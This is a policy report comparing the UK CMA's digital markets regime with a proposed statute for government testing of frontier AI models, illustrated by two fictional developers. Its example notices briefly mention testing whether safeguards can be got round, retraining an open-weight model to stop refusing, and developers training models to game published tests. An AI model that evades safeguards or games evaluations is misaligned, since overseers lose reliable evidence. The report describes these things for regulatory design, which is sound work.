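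Google's designation covers AI Mode but leaves out the Gemini assistant. At launch, Google described AI Mode as combining Search with the capabilities of Gemini 2.0, a model from the same family that runs the assistant. Separating the two products would make little sense for safety testing, because if such a model could help someone make a weapon, the danger would not depend on which product they used. An AI regulator should define a designation by the model and cover every product that uses it, as well as any use inside the company.

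### How far a notice can change

The CMA said that Gemini might come within the designation later and promised to hold a public consultation before adding it, although the Act does not require one. Section 15(4) of the Act lets the CMA issue a revised designation notice at any time during the five years, as long as the designated activity remains substantially the same. The Act sets no procedure for doing this.

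The CMA said it could revise the notice to add Gemini's use for general search, but not its other uses. It said it could not turn a search designation into one for AI assistants in general, because that would be a different activity and would need a new investigation.

Google wanted to know in advance what would lead the CMA to reconsider Gemini. It suggested that the CMA should do so only if the main facts changed, for example if Google began to brand, provide and charge for Gemini together with Search and Gemini became the market leader. The CMA declined to commit to this. It gave examples of factors that might be relevant, including how many people search with Gemini, how else they use it, and how closely Google connects it to its search systems.

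Google also has a continuing duty to judge for itself which of its products, including new ones, fall within the description. This duty matters more for AI than the power of revision. The CMA does not need to issue a new notice each time Google changes Search. An AI regulator could hardly issue one for each new model, but a good description would cover each one from the day it existed.

A poor description of the activity would be hard to fix under section 15(4). Suppose a regulator designates a developer for "providing a general-purpose chatbot", and the developer then builds a system that runs laboratory experiments and does not interact with the public. That is probably not substantially the same activity, so the regulator would have to start again. The broader wording suggested earlier, "developing, storing and using frontier models", would cover both systems, but the company would know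 less about what the regulator might do. When Google made a similar complaint, the CMA promised clarity in each individual rule. It seems right to follow that approach by describing the activity broadly and wording each test narrowly.

The CMA can also set rules that cover a product left out of the notice. The Act allows some requirements to deal with a firm's use of its power to favour products outside the designated activity. Google argued that applying rules to Gemini in this way would defeat the purpose of designation, but the CMA disagreed. For example, the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*, which imposed a rule on publishers' content in June 2026, defines Google's AI services to include the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, a platform on which businesses build their own AI products, although both are outside general search.

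The promised consultation on Gemini does not seem to have happened. News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) still described the assistant as out of scope on 6 November 2026, nearly 13 months after the decision. Without newer usage figures, it is hard to tell whether the CMA is being patient or slow. Because a promise to keep something under review has no deadline, an AI statute could require the regulator to revisit the description at least once a year, and sooner if a developer reported a major new capability.

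### Forecasting five years ahead

The Act requires the CMA to make a five-year forecast. The CMA asks whether any foreseeable change is likely to be big enough, and to come soon enough, to remove the firm's current power, without trying to predict exactly how the industry will develop. A lack of clear and convincing evidence of such a change generally counts towards a finding that the power is entrenched.

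Google said the CMA had reversed the burden of proof by asking for "clear and convincing" evidence of change. The CMA denied this, saying it had weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities, with no presumption either way, and did not have to show that Google's power would definitely last. Google's complaint has some force, since the wording seems to favour the status quo. But the status quo is a reasonable starting point when a company has held over 90% of a market for so long.

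Google also argued that the CMA had underestimated AI and should have examined market trends, projections, share prices, research investment and the history of innovation. The CMA based its answer partly on the low figures for AI search and uncertainty about their growth. It also gave two more persuasive reasons that did not depend on predicting the technology. Google had already added AI to Search and built its own assistant, so it could respond if habits changed. And the barriers facing other search engines, such as Google's default deals and its huge store of search data, would also hold back many AI rivals.

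The CMA reached a similar conclusion about phones. It opened both mobile investigations on 23 January 2025 and, as Mondaq's *Choice Screens And Data Dreams* records, published proposed decisions on 23 July. It made the final decisions on 22 October, the last day of the nine months. Google's designation covers the Android operating system, app distribution, and browsers and their engines, according to AiSeek's *CMA designates Google’s mobile platform with strategic market status* (2026).

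In the mobile cases, the CMA found that AI was unlikely to remove either company's market power within five years. The argument is simpler than in search. Almost every UK smartphone runs Apple's or Google's software, and AI assistants reach phone users largely as apps on those systems. Their developers need Apple or Google to distribute the apps and to let them work with the rest of the phone. A very good assistant might make people care less about which phone they own, but they would still need one. In its search decision, the CMA also noted that Android and Chrome give Google influence over how people reach rival services, including AI ones.

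A little over a year later, neither forecast has proved wrong, though the one on search already looks less secure. In September 2026 the CMA changed its proposed rule on choice screens, the menus that let people pick a search provider, so that AI assistants could appear on them. It cited the growing use of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said people were increasingly using AI assistants as their search service. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had described that use as low. Still, a rule that makes Google offer its rivals to users is useful only if Google remains powerful. In mobile, the CMA's *Google's mobile platform* shows that the regulator was still calling for evidence on app store rules in April 2026, which it probably would not have done if it expected phones to stop mattering soon.

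Forecasting what AI models will be able to do differs from the CMA's task, which was to judge whether something that already existed would continue. The causes the CMA studied, such as contracts, habits and data, usually change slowly. A safety regulator would have to predict the abilities of a model nobody has yet trained, without a 15-year record of stable results. Even developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

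The consequences of a mistake also differ. The CMA can revoke Google's designation if it has overestimated how long Google's power will last, and the harm is some unnecessary regulation. If a safety regulator wrongly decides that a developer's models will stay harmless for five years, someone may be hurt before the regulator can correct the decision.

One part of the CMA's method does carry over. The list of big spenders changes slowly, so a regulator could keep a frontier developer designated until there was good evidence that it had fallen behind. That forecast, much like the CMA's, is about a company and does not determine which dangers to test for. An AI statute should not require the regulator to decide those five years in advance. The regulator could designate a developer on present facts and revise the tests as often as the models change, provided the law lets it change a rule quickly.

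## How a rule for one firm is written and changed

The CMA must consult the public before it makes even a small change to a rule for a designated firm. Sections 19 to 25 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* set out this duty and limit what a rule can be about. An AI statute would need different wording on both points.

### The limits on a conduct requirement

The CMA can impose a conduct requirement only if it considers the rule proportionate for at least one of three objectives in section 19. All three concern "users or potential users" of the designated activity, who can be businesses as well as individuals:

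- fair dealing: the firm treats users fairly, and they can deal with it on reasonable terms
- open choices: users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other firms
- trust and transparency: users have the information they need to understand the service and to decide whether and how to use it

Section 19 doesn't define "proportionate". The CMA's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (CMA194, 2024) sets out the working test. A proportionate rule must achieve its aim, be no more onerous than it needs to be, and not create disadvantages out of proportion to that aim. If several options would work equally well, the CMA must choose the least onerous. The CMA weighs the effects on the firm, other businesses and consumers, usually without putting exact figures on them, and expects the firm and anyone else affected to supply evidence. It also considers whether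 foreseeable changes in technology would make the rule useless.

The CMA must also "have regard in particular" to the likely benefits for consumers. These can be indirect, as when a rule helps businesses that are likely to pass on the gains through lower prices or better products.

Finally, the rule must belong to one of the 13 permitted types in section 20. Five types require a firm to do something, such as handle complaints properly or warn users before a change that would materially affect them. The other eight stop a firm from doing something, such as favouring its own products, using data unfairly or restricting how well other companies' products work with the service. The CMA can word a rule of any type as an order or a ban.

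The CMA must publish its notice to the firm, which must set out the rule, the activity it applies to and the CMA's reasons, including the objective, the expected benefits and the permitted type of rule it falls under. The notice must also give the dates the rule takes effect and the designation ends, and explain how the rule fits with any others on the same firm. A rule normally ends with the designation unless the CMA revokes it earlier, but the CMA can still pursue a breach that happened while the rule was in force.

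### Why the Act cannot authorise a safety test

Suppose the CMA had designated an AI developer for its chatbot and wanted AISI to test whether the next model could break into computer networks. The people at risk might be patients in a hospital whose systems an attacker shut down using the model. Many of them would never have used the chatbot, and those who had would not be harmed as users. The attacker is the user, and the objectives are about treating users fairly and giving them a free choice of chatbots.

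The trust and transparency objective comes closest to supporting a requirement to test frontier AI. One permitted type of requirement covers giving users clear and accurate information, so the CMA could probably make the developer tell customers how often its chatbot gets things wrong. It might also be able to make the developer measure this first. But the rule would have to help users understand the service or decide how to use it. A test of whether the model can attack a power station would do neither if only officials saw the results, and publishing them might help attackers choose a model.

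Ministers couldn't solve this by adding to the list of permitted types. Under section 20(4) of the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State can modify the list by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. But this power covers only section 20. Even with a new type called "submit models for testing", the CMA would still have to show that the test was proportionate for one of the objectives in section 19, and it could impose the rule only on a firm with entrenched market power.

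"Public interest" is one of the grounds for an interim enforcement order under section 32, but the CMA can make such an order only while it is investigating a suspected breach of an existing conduct requirement. It therefore can't use this power without a valid rule to enforce. Its investigatory power to demand a demonstration or test likewise exists to support its work on digital markets.

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment in the House of Lords that would have required the CMA to promote competition for the benefit of "consumers and citizens", rather than consumers alone. The Act does not include it. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, also asked the CMA to count the wider interests of citizens when assessing a rule's benefits. The peers' amendment would still not have allowed safety tests, because the CMA's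 task would have remained promoting competition.

### What a testing statute would need instead

A testing statute would need its own objectives, and two would probably be enough. One would be to reduce the risk of serious harm to people, essential services or national security in the UK, whether or not the victims use the model. The other would be to give the regulator and ministers reliable, independent evidence of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

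The objective about evidence matters because of the proportionality requirement. If preventing harm were the only objective, a developer could argue that a test was disproportionate until someone had shown its model to be dangerous, even though the test is meant to find out whether it is. With a separate objective about evidence, the regulator would only need reasonable grounds to think the model might have the capability.

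A duty to weigh the expected reduction in harm against the drawbacks of delay would replace the duty to consider consumer benefits. The regulator would also have to consider the security risk of giving more people access to a powerful model.

The list of permitted types would change completely. A regulator in charge of testing would need to be able to make a developer do the following:

- give named testers access to a specified version of a model
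- run specified tests and hand over the complete results
- notify the regulator before a specified event, such as a release
- keep model versions and records for long enough that someone can repeat a test
- report incidents and material changes in capability
- submit for testing the same version that it will release or use
- leave testers free to tell the regulator what they find

The House of Commons committee wants a power to delay or prohibit a release. If Parliament adds that power, it should probably put it in a separate part of the statute with its own legal test, because a delay or ban would affect a developer far more than testing would. If the regulator could impose a ban under the same provision it uses to require tests, developers would have reason to fight every routine test as though it were a ban.

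It seems sensible to keep the list closed, as in the 2024 Act. Developers would know the limits of what the regulator could require, and Parliament would have to approve any additions. Because approval by both Houses takes time, the statute could use the "made affirmative" procedure for urgent additions. Regulations made this way take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a set period.

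### Who takes part in the drafting, and when

To draft a rule, the CMA settles the aim, looks for rules that would achieve it, and then checks that they are proportionate. If an outcome is easy for the CMA and others to measure, the CMA prefers to set that outcome and let the firm decide how to reach it. Otherwise it specifies the actions the firm must take, usually in general terms at first. It adds detail if the firm fails to comply effectively, or if a clear and persistent problem needs specific steps to correct it.

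The News Media Association wanted the CMA to routinely consider prescriptive rules. It argued from experience with the EU's Digital Markets Act that broad requirements can leave powerful firms too much discretion. This argument is stronger for AI testing, because nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model meets a requirement to be safe, and a general duty to cooperate with testers would let the developer choose the model version, the tools and the date. An AI regulator would therefore need fairly detailed rules from the start.

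The CMA promises to run the regime in a "transparent and participative manner". When it starts work on a rule, it publishes an outline of the process and a timetable. It may invite comments on what the rule should achieve. It gathers evidence from the firm and other businesses through formal information notices, calls, meetings and workshops, and the firm can also give technical briefings. Before publishing a proposal, the CMA may show extracts to the firm and others so they can identify anything confidential.

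The CMA then publishes a draft rule for anyone to comment on, usually with draft interpretative notes explaining how it understands the wording. At the same time, it may ask how long the firm needs to prepare and what the firm's compliance reports should contain. It must also consult certain other regulators, including Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, if the rule might affect their work.

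After the consultation, the CMA collects any further evidence it needs, and a committee of its Board normally decides whether to impose the rule. At least half of the committee must be non-executive Board members or members of the CMA's panel. If the rule doesn't take effect immediately, the CMA expects the firm to explain how it will comply and to talk to the businesses affected.

techUK, a trade association for technology companies, passed on a question from industry about how consultation and the participative approach would work. The guidance has a table of the stages, but the CMA can depart from it when it has good reason. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a rule. For its requirement on fair search ranking, the CMA took exactly 20 weeks from publishing the proposal on 28 January 2026 to making the final decision on 17 June, and it had started work earlier.

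This approach works in competition cases partly because the affected businesses take part. Publishers and travel sites can lose money when Google moves them down its results, so they answer consultations. Most people whom a dangerous model might harm do not know they are at risk, and a hospital is unlikely to comment on the design of a cyber test. The developer would then be the best-informed party in most discussions. An AI regulator should therefore have a duty to consult AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, much as the CMA has to consult Ofcom.

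### Changing a rule after it takes effect

The CMA must consult the public before it varies a rule, just as it must before it imposes or revokes one. Section 24 of the 2024 Act, which contains the duty to consult, mentions only imposing and revoking, but under section 19(3) references to imposing a requirement include varying one. The proportionality test and the list of permitted types therefore also apply to every variation. The CMA reads the Act in the same way.

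Parliament made no exception for small changes to conduct requirements, but it gave the CMA more freedom over enforcement orders, which deal with breaches. Under section 31, the CMA "may" consult before making or varying an enforcement order.

The only allowance the guidance makes for a minor or technical variation is that the CMA will typically need less evidence and a less detailed review than for a more intrusive rule. Neither section 24 nor the guidance sets a minimum length for a consultation. The CMA can consider its own timetable when setting the length, but it promises to give people enough time to make their arguments.

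A consultation on a small correction could presumably last only a week or two. The CMA would still have to publish the proposal and its reasons, consider the replies and issue a revised notice, so a rough estimate for the whole process is at least a month.

The CMA can avoid some variations by keeping detail out of the notice. It can update its interpretative notes when technology changes, typically after talking to the firm and others. It can change what goes into compliance reports by issuing a new reporting notice, perhaps after informal discussion. The guidance doesn't describe a formal public consultation for either kind of change.

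The notes cannot add to the rule, however, and the firm can take a different approach if it shows that this also complies. Google evidently thought the difference between notes and rule mattered, because when the CMA first proposed using the notes on its ranking rule to protect experiments with new search features, Google asked for an exemption in the rule itself. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA agreed to a narrower exemption than Google had wanted.

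Broad wording can also make a change to the rule unnecessary, as it can with a designation notice. Google announced new AI features for Search four weeks before that decision, and the CMA concluded that the rule would cover them as written.

An AI regulator could wait a month for most changes to a testing requirement, but some would be needed sooner. If AISI learned that criminals had found a new way to make models attack hospitals, and a developer planned to release a model six days later, the regulator would need to add a test within days.

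Publicity is a harder problem than delay. If the regulator published a proposed cyber test for comment, the developer could train its model to do well on it, and attackers might learn from it too. The Act partly solves this by letting the CMA publish a description of a proposed rule instead of its text, and take account of confidentiality when deciding how to consult.

A testing statute could go further by splitting each requirement into two documents. A public notice would set out the developer's duties, the areas for testing and the maximum length of the tests, and the regulator would have to consult publicly before changing any of these. A confidential specification would list the tests themselves, and the regulator could change it after giving the developer and AISI a few days to comment.

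Parliament would have to make the specification binding and provide that changing it does not count as varying the notice. Otherwise the developer could go to court and argue that the regulator had avoided its duty to consult. For emergencies, the statute could let the regulator vary the notice first and consult afterwards. The change would lapse after perhaps 60 days unless the regulator confirmed it.

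When the CMA reviews a conduct requirement under section 25, it must consider whether the rule is working, whether the firm is complying, and whether to change or revoke the rule or take enforcement action. But the section sets no date for these reviews. The Act does require a review date in each pro-competition order, a separate tool for dealing with the causes of weak competition. A testing requirement should have one too, since its tests could become too easy within months.

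### Two testing requirements

The two requirements below are this report's own example, and no government or regulator has proposed them. In the example, Parliament has passed a statute with the objectives and permitted types of requirement suggested above, and the regulator has designated two fictional developers.

Alder sells access to a closed model, which runs only on computers that Alder controls. In earlier tests, its models were very good at breaking into networks. Birch publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify its models. The time limits are suggestions and aren't based on evidence about how long such tests take.

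These terms are common to both notices:

- Trigger: AISI must test any model more capable than the last one it tested before the developer releases it. The developer must also notify the regulator if its own tests show a material rise in capability in any test area.
- Access: the developer must give AISI the version it intends to release and a version with the safeguards switched off, and must provide engineers to answer questions.
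- Test areas: attacks on computer networks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The individual tests are in the confidential specification.
- Timing: the testing period starts when AISI confirms that its access works. Days on which access fails do not count.
- Reporting: the developer must hand over all its own results in the test areas when testing starts, and must reply in writing to AISI's findings before it releases the model.
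- Review date: the notice takes effect on 1 March 2028, and the regulator must review it and publish the outcome by 1 September 2028.

The remaining terms differ:

| Term | Alder (closed model) | Birch (published weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional triggers | Routine use of a new model inside Alder; a new tool or weaker safeguards on a released model | Giving the weights to another company; publishing a modified version |
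| Form of access | A secure connection to Alder's computers, with the strongest tools that any customer or employee has | A copy of the weights on secure government computers, with permission to retrain the model |
| Additional tests | A complete attack on a simulated company network; whether the model stays within its authorised targets; whether outsiders can get round the safeguards and whether Alder notices | Both common test areas again, after AISI has retrained the model to stop refusing requests and added freely available tools |
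| Testing period | 20 working days, or 5 for a new tool or weaker safeguards | 40 working days, with one extension of 20 if AISI gives reasons |
| Additional reports | Figures on misuse every month; serious incidents within 24 hours | A digital fingerprint showing that the published file is the one AISI tested; any dangerous modified version that Birch learns of in the next 12 months |
| Additional reviews | After a serious incident | 90 days after each publication |

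Most of the differences depend on what each developer can do after release. Alder can block a customer, strengthen a safeguard or withdraw the model, so the regulator can accept a shorter test and rely more on later reports. Birch can't recall its model once thousands of people have copied it. It also can't see how they use it, so there would be little point in asking Birch for monthly misuse figures.

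The same difference affects how much credit AISI should give each firm's safeguards. Alder's customers can try to trick the model, but they can't retrain it without Alder's help. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain Birch's model to stop refusing dangerous requests. AISI should count Birch's safeguards only if they still work after such retraining.

Alder's notice covers internal use because a model that is very good at attacking networks could do damage before any customer has access to it. Birch's notice does not cover internal use because earlier tests did not find its models as strong. If later tests did, the regulator could extend the notice to internal use, but would have to consult publicly first.

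Birch would have some reason to complain, because it would wait twice as long as Alder, possibly with a weaker model and less money. Under a proportionality test like the CMA's, the regulator would have to consider whether a lighter rule would work equally well. Such a rule could, for example, let Birch offer the model from its own servers after 20 working days and publish the weights only when AISI had finished the retraining tests. The notice should probably allow this, because Birch would get customers sooner and could still withdraw the model if AISI found something serious.

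Suppose AISI confirms on Monday 5 June 2028 that it has working access to Alder's next model. The 20 working days would normally end on Friday 30 June, but the connection fails for two days, so the period runs until Tuesday 4 July.

In the second week, AISI hears about a new method of attacking hospital networks. The attack falls within an existing test area, so the regulator adds a test to the specification after giving Alder three days to comment. AISI also notices that the model is unusually good at changing people's political views. Persuasion is outside both test areas, so the regulator would have to consult publicly on varying the notice. Any new test would almost certainly come too late for this release.

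Once the period has ended and Alder has replied to AISI's findings, the testing requirement no longer prevents Alder from releasing the model, even if the findings are bad. To stop the release, the regulator would have to use the separate power to delay or prohibit it.

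## What the CMA imposed and accepted in 2026

The CMA imposed its first three conduct requirements in June 2026, all on Google's search business. It sent a fourth back for a second consultation. On mobile platforms, it accepted promises from Apple and Google before proposing any rule.

| Requirement on Google search | Main duty | State | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher controls | Let publishers keep their content out of Google's generative AI | Imposed 3 June 2026 | Nine months |
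| Fair ranking | Rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria | Imposed 17 June 2026 | Six months |
| Data portability | Let people send their search data to other companies | Imposed 17 June 2026 | Three months |
| User choice | Offer Android and Chrome users a choice of search services | Second consultation closed 9 October 2026 | Not yet set |

### Publisher controls

A news site that wants readers from Google has to let Google read its pages. Google also uses those pages to write AI Overviews, which may answer a reader's question so well that they don't visit the site. The new requirement gives publishers tools to keep their content out of such features, a step the CMA describes as a world first. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web that people in Britain can see, not just newspapers (Fortune, 2026).

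The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) mostly sets standards and leaves Google to decide how to meet them. Google must give publishers "effective controls", explain clearly how it uses their content, supply detailed figures on how people engage with that content in AI features, and take "reasonable steps" to attribute content accurately.

The CMA made the rule stricter after consultation. Its January draft let publishers opt out of AI features in search and of AI model training outside search. The final version also lets them opt out of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected material. Without this addition, Google might have excluded a publisher's articles from a model's initial training but used them to fine-tune it later.

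The extra work for Google was probably modest. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*, Google already had a control for training, Google-Extended, and told the CMA it did not expect to need another. In March 2026, while the CMA was still considering the draft, Google announced it was developing an opt-out from generative AI features in search. The CMA took this as a sign that the rule would not be very burdensome. Google may have had its own reasons for building the opt-out, but the timing suggests that the draft rule contributed to the decision.

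Google has until 3 March 2027 to make all the changes, though the CMA expects it to offer important controls well before then. Google must publish compliance reports, with supporting data, every six months for the first year.

Movement for an Open Web argued that Google should need a publisher's opt-in consent to use its content for anything beyond ordinary search links. Researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”* doubted that an opt-out would work. They suggested that Google might have to use separate software to collect pages for search and for AI.

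The rule also does not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA has told a parliamentary committee that it will monitor what publishers earn and could start work on payment for content if publishers do not get a fair exchange of value.

### Fair ranking

The fair ranking requirement covers unpaid ("organic") search results, including those in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must not favour a site because its owner buys advertising, or penalise one because its owner has exercised a legal right. It must judge its own products by the same criteria as other companies'. It must also warn publishers of important changes and give them a proper way to complain.

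One publisher had told the CMA that Google penalised two sections of its website and rejected six requests to reconsider, giving feedback on only one, before a seventh request succeeded. Lovehoney, a retailer of sexual wellness products, estimated that it had spent more than £140,000 on its dispute over SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content.

The January draft was vague about what Google had to tell businesses, and when. It required "sufficient notice" of "material changes" without defining either term in the rule itself. The accompanying documents suggested 30 business days. In the final rule, the CMA replaced this with two definitions, each with its own minimum notice period:

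- An "actionable" change is one that publishers can respond to, such as a new policy against spam. Google must give 30 business days' notice.
- A "significant and explainable" change may shift rankings a lot, and Google can explain it, but publishers can't do anything specific about it. An example is a new system for interpreting what people type. Google must give 15 business days' notice.

Google had asked for this split. It also objected to a draft requirement that would have let the CMA make Google investigate and publish a report if complaints suggested that a ranking policy was damaging another UK market. Google argued that investigating was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. Google now has to notify the CMA when at least 50 different publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its full introduction in the UK.

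Google had also suggested 50. With a fixed number, both sides at least know when the duty applies. But a change that ruined 20 specialist retailers would not trigger the duty, so the CMA would have to hear about the problem some other way.

The CMA refused some of Google's other requests. Google wanted to report once a year from the start, but it must report every six months in the first year and can move to annual reports only if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA also introduced a standard that Google should answer within 14 business days when a publisher asks it to reconsider a penalty. That standard is in the interpretative notes rather than the rule, so it is not strictly binding.

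The biggest concession was on independent checking. In January the CMA proposed that an outside expert audit Google's ranking processes at the start. It reasoned that the main problem was publishers' lack of trust, so an independent report would be valuable in itself. Seven respondents supported the audit. Google called it unnecessary and inefficient, and offered to do its own.

The CMA dropped the audit "in the first instance". It instead asked Google for an implementation plan within a month and for details of its internal policies, monitoring and governance. It can still commission an outside report if it becomes concerned. The CMA's original argument seems better, because Google's description of its own controls is unlikely to reassure people who distrust Google. An AI regulator could not sensibly make the same concession, since independent testing would be the main purpose of its rules.

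### How the CMA justified the fair ranking rule

To judge whether the rule was proportionate, the CMA first estimated that the draft would cost Google up to £15 million over five years, made up of:

- up to £5 million to turn an existing policy on fair results into a legal duty, which was Google's own estimate
- up to £1 million a year to deal with complaints and carry out a few investigations
- up to £1 million a year to publish information about changes

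The CMA then calculated the benefits needed to cover this cost. Google had claimed in a study of its economic impact that businesses receive £8 in profit from Google Search and Ads for every £1 they spend on Google Ads. Google earns £10 billion to £20 billion a year from search advertising in the UK, so the CMA valued these services to the UK at £80 billion to £160 billion. It concluded that an increase of less than 0.01% in this value would cover the cost of the rule. Spread over five years, the cost is £3 million a year, or about 0.004% of £80 billion.

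The benefits could be tiny and still exceed the costs on this calculation, but the same is true of almost any inexpensive rule for a company as large as Google. The calculation is not evidence that there will be any benefits. For that, the CMA relied mainly on what businesses had told it. They said, for example, that sudden ranking changes forced them to move engineers off other work, and that they were reluctant to invest because they thought Google favoured its own services and partners.

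Some of these beliefs about Google may be wrong. The CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary* records that officials had not spot-checked one disputed example, Google's treatment of Reddit. They answered that publishers' lack of trust and information already appeared to be affecting investment. The CMA had better evidence of distrust than of unfair ranking. Still, given the complaints about penalties and SafeSearch, CCIA, a trade association for communications and technology firms, went too far in calling the proposal "Regulation without evidence of a problem".

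The same kind of calculation could help a safety regulator, which could also estimate the costs of its requirements but not the benefits. Suppose a set of tests costs a developer £10 million, including the cost of delay, and a successful attack using the model would cost the UK £10 billion. The tests are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. The regulator would still need some reason to think the tests could reduce it by that much.

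Google proposed a lighter alternative. It would publicly commit to follow its own fairness policies, host an annual roundtable with the CMA, and produce an annual report in public and confidential versions. The CMA rejected this because Google could change its own obligation by amending the policies, publishers would get no better warning of ranking changes, and a problem might continue for a long time before anyone could raise it at a roundtable. The first objection would apply equally to a law that only required AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

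The CMA also declined to extend the rule to paid-for results. Google ranks these differently, partly by how much the advertiser bids, and businesses had given few specific examples of unfairness.

After the consultation, Google said the CMA had understated the costs, particularly of examining effects on other markets. The CMA replied that it had dealt with this by taking over that work. The three respondents who explicitly discussed proportionality all thought the benefits would outweigh the costs, but they were businesses with an interest in how Google ranks them.

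### Data portability and choice screens

Under the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), Google must provide free tools for transferring a person's search data to another company, if that person authorises it. For example, someone who signs up to a travel service can let it use their past Google searches to suggest holidays.

Google already offered this voluntarily. SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK* explains that the requirement makes the existing process legally binding so that other businesses can invest in products that depend on it. Google probably got only three months to comply because the process already existed. The CMA received 15 submissions on the draft and kept the basic right it had proposed in the final rule.

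The CMA's *Data portability CR notice* ties Google's data portability duty to the standard Google meets in the European Economic Area, where EU law already requires portability, so the CMA did not have to design its own technical standard. Google must state in its compliance reports how far it has followed the CMA's interpretation of the rule, according to the CMA's *Data portability interpretative notes*. An AI regulator could similarly borrow a foreign testing standard if a good one existed, but the UK's protection would then depend partly on decisions made abroad.

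The user choice proposal has taken longer. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes the January draft, which would have required a choice screen in the Chrome browser and made Google's existing choice screens on Android phones legally mandatory. The consumer group Which? (2026) pointed out that the draft treated Google's search app and search widget inconsistently. The app would always use Google, but the widget could apparently use either Google or the user's chosen provider.

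The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a more basic objection, arguing that earlier choice screens, including one for browsers on Microsoft's software, had only modest and short-lived effects on the market. If so, repeated screens would mostly waste the time of people who had already decided what they wanted.

The CMA published a stronger version on 23 September and gave people 16 days to comment. Google would have to show the choice screen when someone first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, then prompt them every year to choose a default. AI assistants could appear on the screen if they met technical and security criteria. Google would also have to make sure that every search provider on the screen attributes publishers' content fairly, so a rule addressed only to Google would affect how its rivals behave.

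Respondents included OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo. News Anyway reported on 6 November that the requirement was still a proposal. The CMA expects to make a final decision by the end of 2026.

### The promises from Apple and Google

The CMA took a different approach to app stores, announcing commitments from Apple and Google on 10 February 2026. Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* says the companies would tell businesses more about how they review and rank apps and use developers' data. Apple also agreed to give developers a way to request access to features of its iPhone and iPad software. The CMA published Google's final commitments on 1 April, according to News Anyway's *CMA adds Katie Kapernaros to Google mobile subcommittee, replacing Martin Coleman* (2026).

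These commitments are very likely not legally binding. Steptoe calls them voluntary, though other accounts have called them binding. Under section 36 of the Act, the CMA can accept a commitment only while it is investigating a suspected breach of a conduct requirement. It had not yet imposed a conduct requirement on anyone when it published Google's final commitments in April 2026, so it could not have accepted any commitments under section 36.

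The Act has a similar power for pro-competition investigations, but there is no sign that the CMA had opened one. The commitments are therefore best understood as public promises, and the CMA could not fine Apple for breaking one. It would have to propose, consult on and impose a conduct requirement, which took at least 18 weeks in the search case.

Voluntary commitments were faster than imposed requirements. The CMA had Google's final text 161 days after designating its mobile platform, but took 236 days after the search designation to impose the first search requirement. The commitments resemble AISI's agreements with AI developers, except that Apple and Google know the CMA could impose a rule if they broke their promises.

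The CMA has since proposed a formal rule on "steering", which means telling an app's users that they can pay outside the app store. Apple bans this in the UK and Google restricts it. The CMA consulted on the proposal for Google from 30 June to 28 July 2026. The CMA would expect Google's steering fees to be lower than its current app store charges, and developers to pass the savings on to customers or invest them in their businesses.

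Google had again acted first, announcing new worldwide terms for its Play Store on 24 June. These would let developers steer customers, subject to some restrictions and revised fees, and were due to take effect in the UK on the day the consultation opened. The CMA said it would assess what difference they made. It published the consultation responses on 14 August, and News Anyway reported no decision by 6 November.

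### From opening a case to the first binding duty

The table counts the days from the opening of each investigation.

| Step | Google search | Apple and Google mobile platforms | Microsoft business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 14 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | 14 May 2026 |
| Proposed designation | 24 June 2025 (day 161) | 23 July 2025 (day 181) | 16 October 2026 (day 155) |
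| Final designation | 10 October 2025 (day 269) | 22 October 2025 (day 272) | Due by 13 February 2027 (day 275) |
| Commitments announced | None | 10 February 2026 (day 383) | None |
| Draft requirement | 28 January 2026 (day 379) | 30 June 2026, steering (day 523) | None |
| First requirement imposed | 3 June 2026 (day 505) | None reported by 6 November 2026 (day 652) | None |
| First deadline to comply | 17 September 2026, data portability (day 611) | None | None |
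| Last deadline to comply | 3 March 2027, publisher controls (day 778) | None | None |

Designation took just over half of the 505 days in the search case. Automatic designation would avoid most of that time, but the CMA needed another 236 days after designation, including 110 to prepare the drafts and 126 to consult and decide.

In June 2025, the CMA published a "roadmap" of possible rules alongside the proposed designation, although it could have consulted on its first rules then. The drafts followed 218 days later. Sarah Cardell had announced this extra step in a March 2025 speech. The CMA said the roadmap would show which issues it was likely to act on early and which it would leave until later. Businesses may have found the roadmap useful, but it gave them no rights.

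The CMA has made reasonably good progress on its own roadmap for search. It drafted requirements for all four of its early priorities and imposed three of them within a year. It has made less progress on the rest. In June 2026 it still described fair treatment of specialised search services, such as flight comparison sites, and greater transparency in search advertising as only possible measures. In its January papers, the CMA said it was considering its next steps on specialised search in light of a European Commission investigation into Google.

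In mobile, where the CMA published its roadmaps on 23 July 2025, more than 11 months passed before the steering proposal.

The CMA has not announced any finding that Google has breached any of the three requirements, though it would be early for one. By the end of November 2026, only the data portability deadline had passed, and Google's first six-monthly reports on publisher controls and fair ranking should be due in December.

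### Criticism of the first rules

Businesses that depend on Google mostly wanted faster or tougher action. Skyscanner and the News Media Association thought six months was too long for Google to implement fair ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) argued that the January package would do little to help rival search engines because it would not open up the ways rivals reach users or give them the important data they lack. The institute seems right, because fair ranking and publisher controls may make Google treat websites better but would not give anyone another search engine.

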